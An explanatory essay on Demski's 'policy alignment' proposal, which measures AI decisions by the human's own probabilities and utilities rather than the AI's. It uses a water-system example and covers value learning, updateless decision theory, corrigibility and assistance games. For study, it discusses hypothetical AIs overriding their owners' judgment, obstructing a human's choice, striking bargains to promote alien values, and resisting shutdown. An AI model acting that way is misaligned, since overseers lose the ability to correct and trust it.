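# Checking an AI's Decisions Against a Human's Probabilities and Utilities When the Human Cannot Follow Its Reasoning

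## The question and the idealised human it assumes

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems act as the people they serve would want. Part of it concerns decisions that those people cannot follow, because the AI has evidence they lack, has done calculations they could not do, or uses concepts they do not have. If a person's beliefs and values are definite enough to write down as probabilities and utilities, then some decision is best by those numbers, and we can ask whether the AI chose it and how anyone could tell.

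Suppose an AI proposes to rebuild a region's water system. The human who has to approve the work gives the plan a 0.4 chance of working. They assign a utility of 0 to leaving the old system alone, +10 to a successful rebuild and −10 to a failed one, so they would refuse. But the AI has evidence e, such as years of readings from thousands of pressure and soil sensors, that is nine times as likely to turn up if the plan will work as if it will fail. A human who could take in e would approve the plan by a wide margin, but this human cannot read e at all and receives only the AI's recommendation to build.

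### The case in numbers

A probability function gives each proposition a number that represents how strongly someone believes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* lists the rules: no number is negative, a proposition that is true in every possibility gets 1, and if two propositions cannot both be true, the probability that one or the other is true is the sum of their probabilities. P_H is the human's probability function and P_A is the AI's. Since P_H gives 0.4 to the plan working, it must give 0.6 to the plan failing.

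A utility function, written U_H for the human, scores how good each outcome is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, decision theorists today mostly treat utility as a measure of preference, and the preferences need not be selfish. The human here may care only about the households at the far end of the pipes. The zero point and the unit are arbitrary, but the relative sizes of the gaps between scores are meaningful, and a ranking of outcomes alone would not be enough to make the decision.

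The expected utility of an action is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. For building, before anyone looks at e, it is

0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × (−10) = −2,

against 0 for doing nothing. Hence the refusal.

The 0.4 is the human's prior, their probability before they take the evidence into account. To bring in e, split each possibility according to whether e turns up. P_H puts the chance of e at 0.9 if the plan works and 0.1 if it fails, which gives four cells:

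| | e turns up | e does not turn up |
|---|---|---|
| Plan works | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| Plan fails | 0.06 | 0.54 |

Updating on e (philosophers call it conditionalization) means setting the right-hand column to zero, because e rules those possibilities out, and then scaling up the left-hand column until it sums to 1. The left-hand column originally sums to 0.42, so the probability of success given e is 0.36/0.42, or about 0.857. The expected utility of building is now about +7.1.

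Odds give the same result faster. The human starts at 2 to 3 in favour of the plan, multiplies by nine, and arrives at 6 to 1. With these utilities, building beats doing nothing whenever the chance of success is above one half. That requires evidence just over 1.5 times as likely if the plan works as if it fails, so a factor of nine leaves a wide margin. The margin depends on U_H, though. If the human had put a failed rebuild at −70, their ranking of the outcomes would be the same, but the expected utility of building given e would be about −1.4.

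The 0.9 and 0.1 are the human's probabilities, which is odd because the human cannot read the sensor record they describe. The set-up assumes that P_H covers such records anyway, because the human's beliefs have implications about e even if the human cannot work them out. If the two figures came only from the AI, the calculation would mix the AI's opinions with the human's, and the 0.857 would no longer follow from the human's beliefs alone.

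A policy is a rule that says which action to take for each body of evidence the agent might have. With one possible piece of evidence, e, and two actions, there are four policies, and the human can value all of them from their prior. Always building is worth −2 and never building is worth 0. Building only if e turns up is worth 0.36 × 10 − 0.06 × 10, which is +3. Building only if e does not turn up is worth −5. So the human who refuses the plan should, with the same beliefs, also want an AI that builds when it finds e. These preferences are consistent because the human is refusing to build without knowing whether e holds, while the policy worth +3 takes e into account.

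### What coherence requires

All of this assumes that the human is coherent, meaning that one probability function and one utility function can represent their beliefs and preferences. The usual arguments for coherence are based on what happens to people who lack it. Suppose someone gives the water plan a 0.4 chance of working and a 0.7 chance of failing. If they bet as they believe, they would pay $40 for a ticket worth $100 if the plan works and $70 for a ticket worth $100 if it fails. They would spend $110 and collect $100 whatever happens. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book.

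Preferences can be inconsistent in a similar way. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) describes a diner who prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. Offered mushroom, the diner pays a penny to swap it for pineapple, then swaps to onion and back to mushroom for free. The diner now has the original slice and a penny less. No set of scores for the three toppings could produce those choices.

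Coherence does not determine which preferences or probabilities a person should have. The pizza argument gives no reason to prefer pineapple, and the Dutch book argument does not favour 0.4 over 0.04 as a prior for the water plan. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* describes the theory as a minimal account of rationality that sets aside which values are appropriate and which beliefs are reasonable. A coherent human can still be badly wrong about water systems, and a decision that is right by that person's P_H and U_H inherits any errors in them.

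In another respect, coherence is far too demanding for anyone to achieve. A logical truth holds in every possibility, so the rules give it probability 1. A coherent human is therefore certain of every theorem, including those nobody has proved, which is called logical omniscience. Updating on evidence also leaves no room for learning something by working it out. *Bayesian Epistemology*, the encyclopedia's entry, gives the example of Einstein in 1915, who became more confident in general relativity without any new evidence when he derived from it an irregularity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for at least fifty years.

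The assumption of a perfectly coherent human doesn't fit the problem well. Such a human would never need an AI's help with a calculation and could lack only e, while real people who cannot follow an AI often lack both e and the ability to do the calculation. So it seems best to read P_H as a standard, meaning what the human's beliefs commit them to, rather than as a description of what they could compute.

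Theorists assume coherence anyway, mostly to separate the problem of checking the AI from the problem of inconsistent preferences. Suppose the human preferred rebuilding the water system to patching it, patching it to leaving it alone, and leaving it alone to rebuilding it. Whatever the AI did, the human would prefer something else, and we could learn nothing about the AI from its failure to satisfy them. If the human's preferences are coherent, there is a definite answer to what they want, and the remaining problem is checking the AI's decisions against it. A commenter on the essay *What are we assuming about utility functions?* adds that no AI could fully satisfy inconsistent preferences, so replacing them with a utility function is arguably a reasonable compromise. The assumption is common in alignment research, but *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) records that people have disputed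 it for years. Some even doubt that a rational person must be coherent in this sense, for example when they face goods they cannot compare.

### Three questions that are easy to run together

In the idealised case, whether the AI's decision is right by P_H and U_H can be calculated. Given e, building is worth about +7.1 and doing nothing is worth 0, so building is right, even if nobody ever does the calculation. Whether the decision is right is separate from whether the water system ends up working. By the human's probabilities, a right decision to build given e still fails one time in seven. An AI that built without consulting any evidence would succeed four times in ten, but its decision would be wrong even when the system worked.

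Whether anyone can check that the decision is right depends on what they can see, and the human sees only the word "build". Suppose the AI had started from a prior of 0.6 where the human has 0.4, and the sensors had produced a much weaker record, only 1.2 times likelier if the plan works than if it fails. Using its own probabilities, the AI would put the chance of success at about 0.64 and recommend building. By the human's probabilities, the chance would be about 0.44 and the expected utility of building about −1.1. The human would receive the same recommendation, but it would be wrong, even though the AI had been honest and had used the human's utilities.

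To tell the two situations apart, the human needs good reason to believe that the sensor record clears the threshold of 1.5, but doesn't strictly need to read the record. Most of the hope for checking an AI's decisions comes from the fact that this is much less to learn than e itself.

Whether anyone can prove the decision right before the AI acts is a harder question. A good track record may be very strong evidence, but the next recommendation could still be bad. Waiting for the outcome means waiting until the pipes are in the ground, and even then the outcome is weak evidence, because under the human's probabilities a working water system is only about twice as likely after a decision based on e as after one based on nothing. Nobody could go through the possible sensor records one by one in advance, so a proof would have to be about the AI's policy, meaning how it decides across all the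 evidence it might receive. The proof would also need premises connecting P_H and U_H to an actual person. Without them, one might prove that an AI maximises expected utility by some pair of functions without knowing whether those functions are the human's.

Whether an AI is right, whether people have good grounds for relying on it, and whether they can prove anything about it are separate questions. An AI might be right every time without anyone being able to know it. People might also have excellent grounds for relying on an AI even if they could prove nothing about it.

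### Where the question comes from

Abram Demski, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on alignment theory, posed the problem in roughly this form in *Policy Alignment* (2018). He had told a fellow researcher, Stuart Armstrong, that an AI which learns someone's utility function and tries to maximise it is still not perfectly aligned with them, and Armstrong challenged him to produce examples. In reply, Demski imagined a robot helping "a perfectly rational human" who has a probability function and a utility function, setting aside irrationality and limited computing power. He proposed a standard called policy alignment, under which the robot should do what is best according to both the human's beliefs, as given by the probability function, and the human's utility function.

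Demski recognised that the human might not be able to follow the AI, whose evidence could be "a large data stream with some human-incomprehensible parts", and he did not think his own suggestion for dealing with this was entirely satisfactory. One reader raised a similar worry, arguing that an AI that has worked out the winning lottery numbers but cannot explain how should surely buy the ticket, even if its owner would object. The reply in the discussion was that an owner who believes the AI's confidence about lottery tickets tends to match how often it is right will favour a policy of buying in such cases. Without that belief, the owner has no reason to favour it. The defence of policy alignment in the discussion also includes the claim that, if the human is coherent, one can prove that the AI does what the human would want.

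This situation has already arisen, at least in mathematics. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had proved a result about Yang–Mills theory, the equations physicists use for three of the four fundamental forces. Two weeks later, five outside physicists who had reviewed the result said they were satisfied, though of the 1,147-page written proof they said "we do not claim to fully understand" it, as Mint reported in *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. They relied on a version that a computer could check. In a later statement, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) explained that the hard part was establishing whether the theorem proved was the theorem announced. At first it was slightly too weak, and the physicists had to devise stronger tests, which it passed.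 Peter Woit maintains in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the result still falls well short of OpenAI's claims.

Earlier the same month, OpenAI released 722 mathematical preprints in one day. It withdrew three the next day and revised 14 more, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*.

Those reviewers had advantages that the human with the water plan lacks. A computer could determine whether the proof was valid, and they could compare the theorem with a published statement of the Yang–Mills problem, whereas nobody has written down P_H and U_H for a region's water supply.

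## The standard: acting as the human's own beliefs and values recommend

Suppose someone had written down P_H and U_H for the region's water supply and built both into the AI. The AI would still have its own beliefs, P_A, and its designers would have to decide which probabilities it should use to compare building with leaving the old system alone. Demski proposed that it use the human's. That may sound perverse, since people consult an AI because it knows things they don't, and many of the objections to his proposal start from this point.

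### The criterion and the agent it competes with

Demski's post, which first appeared as *policy approval*, gives the criterion as a formula. Write R(e) = a for the proposition that the AI takes action a when its evidence is e. The AI should take whichever action a gives the highest value of

Σ_s P_H(s | R(e) = a) × U_H(s)

where s ranges over all the complete ways the world could be. For each s, the AI finds the probability the human would give it on the supposition that the AI responds to e with a, and multiplies by how good the human thinks s is. The sum of these products is the action's score. Demski allows a causal version for humans who would rather ask what an action brings about than what it is evidence for. No AI has direct access to P_H and U_H, so he counts any attempt to approximate the formula as policy alignment.

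The competing design is the value-learning agent, which maximises the same utilities according to its own probabilities:

Σ_s P_A(s | R(e) = a) × U_H(s)

Demski assumes this agent knows U_H perfectly from the start. If it does something the human objects to, the cause must therefore be its beliefs, not a mistake about the human's values.

If the water-system AI has a prior of 0.9 that the rebuild will succeed, and no sensor record, then building is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = +8 by the AI's probabilities but still −2 by the human's. The value-learning agent builds because it uses its own probabilities, while a policy-aligned AI leaves the old system alone regardless of its own estimate.

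This is a version of one of three cases that *Policy Alignment* offers against value learning. In Demski's version, the AI must decide immediately, and nobody has time to test the hypotheses on which the two sides differ. He concedes that a disagreement this large might never reach that point. A value-learning AI might set up safeguards in advance, for example because it has learned that people want to be involved in big decisions about their future. But if the situation did arise, he thinks the policy-aligned AI would do the right thing and the value-learning AI would not. This judgment doesn't depend on 0.4 being a more accurate prior than 0.9, which he doesn't claim.

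The policy-aligned AI still needs P_A to work out what the human believes and wants, so it can go wrong by misjudging them. If it thought the human gave the plan a 0.7 chance, it would build. But it will not build if it knows the human considers the plan a bad one, whereas a value-learning agent may know this and build anyway. One commenter on the post preferred, for practical purposes, a compromise in which the AI maximises U_H by its own beliefs but asks for clarification when the result departs too far from policy alignment. A gap between +8 and −2 would presumably be large enough to prompt a question, though the human might not understand the AI's explanation.

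### Why the AI can use evidence the human lacks

In ordinary cases, policy alignment doesn't tie the AI to the human's current opinions, as a short piece of algebra shows. If it did, it would face a decisive objection from a commenter called jbash, who strongly opposed the idea of an AI that does what people think they would prefer. In jbash's view, the whole point is to "make use of the fact that it's smarter than I ...".

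Let π be a policy, so that π(e) is the action it assigns to evidence e. Suppose that what the AI does under one body of evidence makes no difference to what happens under any other, or to which evidence turns up. Then the human's expected utility for the whole policy is

EU(π) = Σ_e P_H(e) × EU_H(π(e) | e)

where EU_H(a | e) is the expected utility of action a by the human's probabilities after updating on e. The action for each e appears in only one term of the sum. To make the sum as large as possible, we can therefore maximise each term separately, which means choosing for each e the action the human would choose if they had updated on it.

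For the water system, the two terms are the +3 from building when e turns up and the −5 from building when it doesn't. The best policy is to build only when e turns up, so the AI bases its decision to build on a record the human will never read.

Demski's formula looks slightly different because it assumes only that the AI would respond to e with a, not that e has turned up. This doesn't change the ranking of actions, because the worlds in which e never turns up contribute the same amount whichever way the AI would have responded to it.

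In his replies under *Policy Alignment*, Demski described other ways the AI could outdo the human. It could search through far more plans than the human could and score each one by P_H and U_H. If the human trusts some algorithm's beliefs more than their own, or would under conditions the AI can check, the AI can use that algorithm's probabilities instead, because the human would want it to. He imagined someone who can state a management problem formally but can't solve it, and who trusts a planning program not to cause trouble elsewhere. The AI would run the program and tell them the answer. If they expected the program to exploit loopholes in the problem as stated, the AI wouldn't run it. Demski admitted that people can easily be wrong about which programs to trust.

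Another commenter doubted that the AI would tell the human the answer. Someone who cannot solve a problem gives any particular answer a low probability of being correct, so by P_H, announcing that answer might seem nearly worthless. Demski said he would try to write up a proof that the AI could give the answer. One solution is to count the program's output as part of e. If P_H treats the program as reliable, then the answer is probably correct given that output, just as the plan is probably sound given the sensor record. The difficulty arises only for people who are not fully coherent, since a fully coherent human would have known the answer already.

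The AI can't raise its score merely by talking the human into different beliefs, because the criterion evaluates every action, including persuasion, by the probabilities and utilities the human had beforehand. Explaining the plan will score well if P_H implies that people the AI persuades usually end up better informed, and badly if P_H implies that they usually end up fooled.

### Counterfactual mugging

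The algebra relied on the assumption that the AI's action under one body of evidence has no effect on what happens under another. This assumption fails in counterfactual mugging, a standard example in decision theory. Omega, a being that predicts choices almost perfectly, tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands tails, Omega asks you for $100. If it lands heads, Omega pays you $10,000 only if it predicts that you would have handed over the $100 on tails.

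Once you have seen tails, paying just costs you $100. But before the toss, the policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, and the policy of refusing is worth $0. What you do on tails affects what you get on heads, so the sum no longer splits into separate terms, and the best policy requires an action you would reject after updating.

Some theorists conclude that an agent should follow updateless decision theory (UDT), choosing its whole policy from its prior and not deciding again as evidence comes in. Demski modeled policy alignment on UDT. The AI acts as the human would have wanted, just as a UDT agent's later self acts as its earlier self would have wanted. For a fair comparison, he makes the value-learning agent updateless too, so the agents differ only in whose prior they start from.

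That difference is enough to make them disagree if Omega uses a digit of pi instead of a coin, with odd counting as tails. The AI has a million digits in its memory from startup, and the human knows at most a hundred. Omega picks a digit that only the AI knows, which happens to be odd, and asks for the money. The human considers odd and even equally likely, so for them paying is worth $4,950. But P_A gave an odd digit probability 1 from the start, so by the AI's prior there was never any chance of the $10,000, and a value-learning agent refuses. If Omega approached the human instead, the agent might try to stop the human from taking part.

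Many people will side with the AI. One commenter thought an AI that knows the digit should obviously protect its owner from losing the money. A human who updated on the AI's knowledge would also refuse to pay. Policy alignment therefore isn't always the same as doing what the human would do if they knew what the AI knows. The two are the same for the water system, where nothing depends on what the AI would have done with a different sensor record, but not when something rewards or punishes the AI for choices it would have made in other circumstances.

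Demski accepted that his example would not convince anyone who thinks you should refuse to pay in general, and offered another. Omega puts $1,000 in a box if it predicts that the AI will take half the contents, and otherwise $10. The AI's memory already contains a proof of what Omega does, so by its own prior the amount is settled and taking half only loses money. A value-learning agent takes everything and gets $10. A human who can't tell what is in the box, but expects the prediction to match whatever the AI does, values taking half at $500 and taking everything at $10. (Demski's comment has the policy-aligned agent possibly taking "all the money", but the argument only works if it takes half, and a reader asked whether that was what he meant.)

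Someone replied that a value-learning agent with a good decision theory would also get $500, provided the proof was not part of its prior. Demski answered that it is hard to remove just enough from the prior. His remaining case, "Too Updateless", shows what can happen to an AI that starts out knowing too little. Suppose P_A is the Solomonoff distribution, which favours worlds that short computer programs can generate and contains nothing specific about ours. It might give some other world a higher prior probability than our own. The inhabitants of that world might offer to promote U_H there if the AI promotes their alien values in most other universes, including on Earth. An updateless AI could accept. Demski didn't think this particular bargain especially probable, but he found it plausible that a similar one would come up. A policy-aligned AI would accept only if the human approved, judging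 by their own beliefs.

So he concluded that an updateless AI should use the human's prior, which contains enough information to make sense of the situation but leaves open the questions on which the human is still uncertain. This argument is only as strong as the case for UDT, and Demski wrote in the same discussion that he accepted policy alignment only as far as he accepted UDT, "which is not entirely". The disagreement over the water system doesn't depend on UDT, so it supports his proposal better.

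### Why behaviour cannot separate beliefs from values

Another reason to use P_H is that U_H may not mean much without it. *Policy Alignment* gives the example of an agent devoted to love who seems to ignore all evidence that love isn't real. The agent may consider a loveless universe extremely improbable, or may consider it quite possible but not care what happens there. Both explanations predict the same choices in every situation, including hypothetical ones.

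The general result goes back to Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker, and Demski calls the operation Jeffrey-Bolker rotation. For any proposition X, let U(X) be the expected utility of the world given that X is true. Choose four numbers a, b, c and d, and define

P'(X) = P(X) × (cU(X) + d)

U'(X) = (aU(X) + b) / (cU(X) + d)

Three conditions apply. First, ad − bc must be positive, so that U' rises whenever U rises. Second, cU(X) + d must be positive for every X with positive probability, so that P'(X) is positive too. Third, cU + d must equal 1 when U is the expected utility of the world as a whole, so that the new probabilities sum to 1.

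Suppose four equally likely worlds have utilities 0, 1, 2 and 3, and let a = 1, b = 0, c = 0.2 and d = 0.7. The expected utility across all four worlds is 1.5, and 0.2 × 1.5 + 0.7 = 1, as the conditions require.

| World | P | U | P' | U' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.25 | 0 | 0.175 | 0 |
| Second | 0.25 | 1 | 0.225 | 1.11 |
| Third | 0.25 | 2 | 0.275 | 1.82 |
| Fourth | 0.25 | 3 | 0.325 | 2.31 |

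If the truth is either the first world or the third, the expected utility is 1 under P and U, and 1.11 under P' and U'. If it is either the second or the fourth, the expected utilities are 2 and 1.82. The second prospect is better under both pairs, and every other comparison also gives the same result under both, because U' ranks propositions in the same order as U. A person with P' and U' is more optimistic and has less to gain from the best world than a person with P and U, but they would make the same choices.

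This doesn't affect policy alignment. "The AI responds to e with a" is a proposition, and the criterion ranks actions by the expected utility of that proposition. If we replace P_H and U_H with their rotated versions, the scores change but the order of the actions doesn't, so the AI doesn't need to find out which version is the real one. Demski's colleagues call the pair "probutility", as a reminder that preferences alone cannot separate the probabilities from the utilities.

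The choice between U and U' matters for a value-learning agent, because it keeps the human's utilities but replaces the human's probabilities with its own. Suppose the agent can bring about the second world for certain, or take a gamble that it believes leads to the fourth world with probability 0.4 and to the first with probability 0.6. Under U, the gamble has an expected utility of 1.2 and the certain option has 1, so the agent gambles. Under U', the values are 0.92 and 1.11, so it takes the certain option. The agent's decision therefore depends on which function it happened to learn, even though both fit the human's preferences equally well.

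Watching how someone responds to evidence doesn't reveal which pair of probabilities and utilities they have. One commenter replied that there must be a real difference between beliefs and values, perhaps because new information changes an ideal agent's probabilities but not its utilities. That is true of both the original and the rotated numbers. Suppose the person learns that the fourth world is not the actual one. By the original numbers, the second world now has the same expected utility as the first and third together, 1. If we update P' in the usual way and leave U' unchanged, the two are also equal by the rotated numbers, at 1.11.

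Extra assumptions can narrow the choice to one probability function. If utilities have neither an upper nor a lower limit, only c = 0 keeps cU + d positive everywhere, so the probabilities are unique. A better-known assumption is state independence, that the value of an outcome doesn't depend on which state of the world it occurs in. The statistician Leonard Savage showed how to derive a probability function and a utility function from preferences, given state independence and some further conditions. But state independence may well be false for the love-maximising agent.

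Some recent work doesn't separate the human's beliefs from their tastes, much as Demski suggested. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, study assistance games, in which a human and a robot share a utility function that only the human knows and the robot must learn. Their robot learns a single function that scores whole actions and combines the human's beliefs and tastes, without assuming state independence. In one example, an online retailer's employee must decide whether to refund a customer immediately. An employee who refuses might suspect the customer of lying or might strongly dislike undeserved refunds, and the robot doesn't need to find out which.

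### The lottery ticket

The longest exchange under the post is about the AI that knows the winning lottery numbers but can't explain how. The reader who thought the AI should buy the ticket anyway was almost certainly Rohin Shah, who used nearly the same words about the post in his newsletter on alignment research, *Alignment Newsletter #13* (2018): "I disagree with the post but most likely I don't understand it."

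Demski replied that it depends on what the owner thinks of the AI's confidence. Suppose a ticket costs $2, the prize is $1 million, and a random ticket wins one time in ten million. An owner who thinks the AI's confidence means nothing expects the policy of buying to lose $1.90 per ticket. The policy breaks even if the owner believes that tickets the AI is confident about win one time in 500,000. An owner who gives the AI a 1 per cent chance of really knowing the winning ticket expects the policy to gain nearly $10,000 per ticket. So policy alignment forbids the purchase only if the owner is almost certain that the AI's confidence is worthless. Whether the owner should trust the AI more than that depends on its calibration, meaning how well its confidence matches how often it is right.

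Demski thought the AI should not buy when its owner is that certain. He argued that we don't want AIs to act in ways we have good reason to think are unreliable, and that an AI that buys anyway is not very corrigible, meaning willing to let people correct or stop it. Shah agreed that an AI maximising the true utility function probably wouldn't be corrigible, but saw no problem with that in theory. Corrigibility seemed to him an easier target, not something an aligned AI must have. He added that an unreliable AI would be failing to maximise the utility function.

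He extended this objection to the whole post, arguing that the value-learning agent does badly by U_H in every one of Demski's cases, so the cases show only that maximising a utility function is hard, even for an AI that knows the function. Demski partly agreed. An agent can't see the consequences of its actions in advance, so it has to maximise expected utility as a proxy for utility, and a bad prior can make that proxy a poor one. Demski therefore restated his claim to say that an AI that perfectly maximises your true utility function in expectation, according to some prior, may still not be aligned with you.

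If an AI's prior, P_A, matched the actual universe exactly, by luck or magic, Shah would have been happy to declare the problem solved, even if nobody could justify the prior or explain it to people. Demski would not consider such an AI aligned, because people would have no reason to trust it. They might reasonably decide that it was overconfident and want to shut it down. Demski would consider it aligned if the prior were justified and the AI could explain why in terms people understood. He described his aim as building AI for which there is a good argument that people should trust it to have their interests in mind.

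Demski and Shah agree about how the perfect AI would behave but disagree about what to call it. Demski's notion seems more useful to someone who has to decide whether to let an AI act. An AI with a perfect prior and a badly overconfident AI will both dismiss that person's doubts, and the person has only P_H to tell them apart. But Shah is right that the standard has a drawback. When P_H is wrong about the AI, the human loses the jackpot, even though the AI was right by that standard to let it go.

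Shah also suspected that the proposal amounted to imitation learning, in which an AI copies what people do, and asked how such an AI could outperform them. Demski thought the comparison fairly good but imperfect, because a policy-aligned AI can do things that its owner would approve of but would never have thought of or couldn't have computed. The comparison does point to a practical danger. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, examined agents that pursue a reward but are penalised for straying from a trusted policy. They found that the penalty is no longer a reliable safeguard when the agent is kept close to only a Bayesian prediction of the trusted policy. Policy alignment is a different arrangement, but it would also involve optimising hard against a learned model of a person, and errors in that model could matter in the same way.

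By the end, Shah said he generally favoured approaches like policy alignment for practical reasons, but that the theory behind them confused him.

### Whether human beliefs are good enough

In *Policy Alignment*, Demski calls the objection that human beliefs are too poor to serve as a standard "somewhat true and somewhat not". An updateless agent never replaces its prior, but it usually acts as though it had updated, for the reason shown in the algebra above. If people could eventually learn almost anything, an AI that uses their prior should be able to act as if they had already learned it.

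How far this helps depends on what is wrong with the beliefs. Suppose the human gives the water plan a 0.04 chance of success, where 0.4 would have been sensible. Those are odds of 1 to 24. A sensor record that favours success by a factor of nine raises them to 9 to 24, a probability of about 0.27, and the policy-aligned AI still refuses to build. A second, independent record of the same strength raises the odds to 81 to 24, a probability of about 0.77, and the AI builds. So the AI can overcome a bad prior with enough evidence, as long as the prior isn't exactly 0.

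It can't do the same for a human who is mistaken about what the evidence means. If, under P_H, sensor records are equally likely whether the plan will work or fail, perhaps because the human thinks the contractor has rigged the sensors, the odds will stay at 1 to 24 however many records there are. Even if the AI is sure the sensors are sound, it may act on this only if something else in P_H supports it.

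Wei Dai, the commenter who suggested the name "policy alignment", thought Demski had overlooked the main consideration, which is what probabilities are. If they measure something objective, such as how real each possible world is, he would want the AI to use its greater intellect to find the correct prior. But if they measure how much he cares about each possible world, perhaps the AI should use his prior. He was so unsure what his own prior should be that he doubted an AI should adopt any of it uncritically. Demski answered that someone this unsure would change their beliefs a great deal if they heard good philosophical arguments. An AI working from P_H would take that into account, and might use a lot of computing power to look for such arguments. Still, Demski shared Dai's doubt about whether any person's present beliefs deserve to be locked in forever.

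He returned to the objection in late 2020 with two further points. If the human trusts the AI's model of the world, an AI that starts from the human's prior will trust it too, so nothing is lost by using P_H. If the human doesn't trust the model, an AI that relies on it can make plans the human has reason to oppose, even with a perfect copy of their utility function. He also said that the human prior he meant was the one people would endorse on reflection, not whatever one could extract from their behaviour or brains, which he agreed would be terrible to rely on. That is a better standard, but it is further from anything one could measure and gives up some of the simplicity that made P_H attractive.

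Demski was less sure about a different objection. If people want an AI to respect their beliefs, that wish should already be part of U_H, so a value-learning agent might turn itself into a policy-aligned one. He doubted that it would, but he allowed that people might value an AI's cooperation even when the AI thinks cooperating is otherwise bad for them.

### Differing beliefs in assistance games

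The assistant in an assistance game is the closest thing to a value-learning agent in current research. It is scored by the human's true reward function, which it cannot see, rather than by the human's feedback, so it has one less incentive to deceive them. *AssistanceZero* (2025) shows that assistants can learn to play complex games of this kind.

The question of whose probabilities the assistant should use hardly arises in the usual version of these games. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) follows the earlier literature in assuming that both players know the starting prior, so the human can work out what the robot believes at each step. If the human and AI share a prior as well as a utility function, P_H and P_A are the same function and Demski's two formulas are identical, so his disagreement with value learning cannot be stated in such a model.

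When the players have different information, the human often has more. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a game in which the human observes the hidden state of the world, while the assistant observes only what the human does. Over many rounds, the paper's algorithms achieve at least about 63 per cent of the best joint policy's total reward, minus a shortfall that becomes negligible per round. The paper also proves that guaranteeing a larger share is computationally intractable. In the water case, the AI has the sensor record and the human sees only a recommendation, so the guarantee doesn't carry over.

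*More Than Irrational* (2025) comes closer, because its human and its AI have separate beliefs. The human's beliefs are biased, and the AI continually estimates them along with the human's cognitive limits. It uses these estimates to predict what the human will do next and to judge whether help is worth giving. A policy-aligned AI would need similar estimates, but would treat the human's beliefs as the standard for its own decisions rather than as a bias to allow for. Which treatment is right depends on why the two disagree. A human who gives the water plan a 0.4 chance of success when the AI gives it 0.9 may be biased, or may just have started from a different prior. An AI that always assumes bias will go ahead and build in either case.

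## Why the human cannot simply judge the decision

The most direct way to check an AI's decision against P_H and U_H is to ask the human whether they approve of it. This fails for the water plan because the human can't read the sensor record. People can also be unable to judge a decision when they have all the AI's evidence, and what would help them depends on what they are missing.

### Four things a person might lack

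In the simplest case, the human lacks the evidence to judge the decision. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes a 2017 experiment in which people watched video of a simulated robot hand learning to grasp a ball and rated its attempts. They sometimes thought the hand was grasping the ball when the hand was only in front of it, so they rewarded the wrong behaviour. A side view would presumably have corrected them.

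More evidence doesn't help someone who cannot do the calculation. Suppose the human has a complete map of the region's pipes and the equations for water flow, and the AI proposes settings for 3,000 valves. Together, these determine whether any pipe will burst, but the human couldn't work it out by hand. Lang and Forré give the example of an attempted proof of a mathematical conjecture, where an evaluator can see every line and still not know whether the proof is correct.

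A policy can also be too long to check in full, even if each decision in it is easy to judge. With 20 sensors that each report high or low, there are 1,048,576 possible records, and the policy assigns an action to each. A person who spent one minute on each record would need about two years of nonstop work. With 1,000 sensors, the number of possible records has 302 digits.

Finally, the plan may depend on something the human has no concept for. The AI might choose a route for the main pipe because of a pattern in the soil that engineers have no word for, and the human couldn't say whether they would mind disturbing it.

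Lang and Forré also mention that even someone who knows everything relevant about an outcome may not be able to give a number for how good it is. This is one reason developers usually ask people which of two outputs they prefer.

### What coherence removes on paper

A coherent human is logically omniscient, so they could judge the valve settings. If they accept the map and the equations, and these imply that the settings are safe, they are certain that the settings are safe. They could also judge a policy of any length, because going through a million records is only a long calculation.

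A human whose probabilities are coherent can still lack evidence and concepts. They can work out what to do if e has turned up, but they can't learn by reasoning alone whether it has. P_H also covers only a particular set of propositions, and the rules of coherence only govern how the probabilities of those propositions fit together. If none of them is about the soil pattern, P_H assigns it no probability at all, rather than a low or middling one.

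The person who can't follow the plan is not the ideal reasoner whose P_H sets the standard. Suppose the valve settings really are safe. P_H then assigns probability 1 to their being safe, and the AI is right to use them. But if we ask the person, they might say 0.6 because they have no better estimate. They can't report the right answer, even though the P_H that determines it represents their own beliefs.

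A person's verdict is hard to interpret when they cannot follow the AI's reasoning. If they reject a plan, their beliefs may count against it, or they may have failed to work out what those beliefs imply. An AI's developers could also dismiss any objection as a failure to follow the reasoning. For P_H to restrain an AI in practice, there must be a way to find out what it implies other than asking the person.

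One of Demski's own arguments for policy alignment runs into trouble here. In his counterfactual mugging with a digit of pi, the human considers odd and even equally likely. But the digit is a matter of mathematics, so a coherent P_H would give the true answer probability 1. The human would then refuse to pay, just as the value-learning agent does, and the disagreement would disappear. To keep it, Demski needs P_H to represent what someone with limited computing power could believe, and such beliefs break the rules of probability as usually stated. (Theories of bounded reasoners try to say which rules should replace them.)

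Demski acknowledges part of this in *Policy Alignment*, where he expects human beliefs to be incoherent, "not just because of logical uncertainty" (uncertainty about what follows from what one already knows). The AI would therefore have to separate a person's real beliefs from their irrational ones, much as a value-learning AI must with their desires.

### A policy too big to read

Demski also objects that "the policy is too big". Even if the AI turns a person's beliefs into a coherent P_H, that P_H may still be unable to represent important possibilities. He suggests that the AI choose among compact, abstract descriptions of its policy instead of complete lists of what to do in each case. He compares this to policy selection by logical inductors, which are algorithms that assign probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them.

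For the water system, the human might compare "build if pressure stays in the safe range at 95 per cent of the sensors" with a handful of similar rules. They could judge each rule without going through the records. But the best short rule may be worse than the best policy, since a short rule can't include any pattern too complicated to state briefly.

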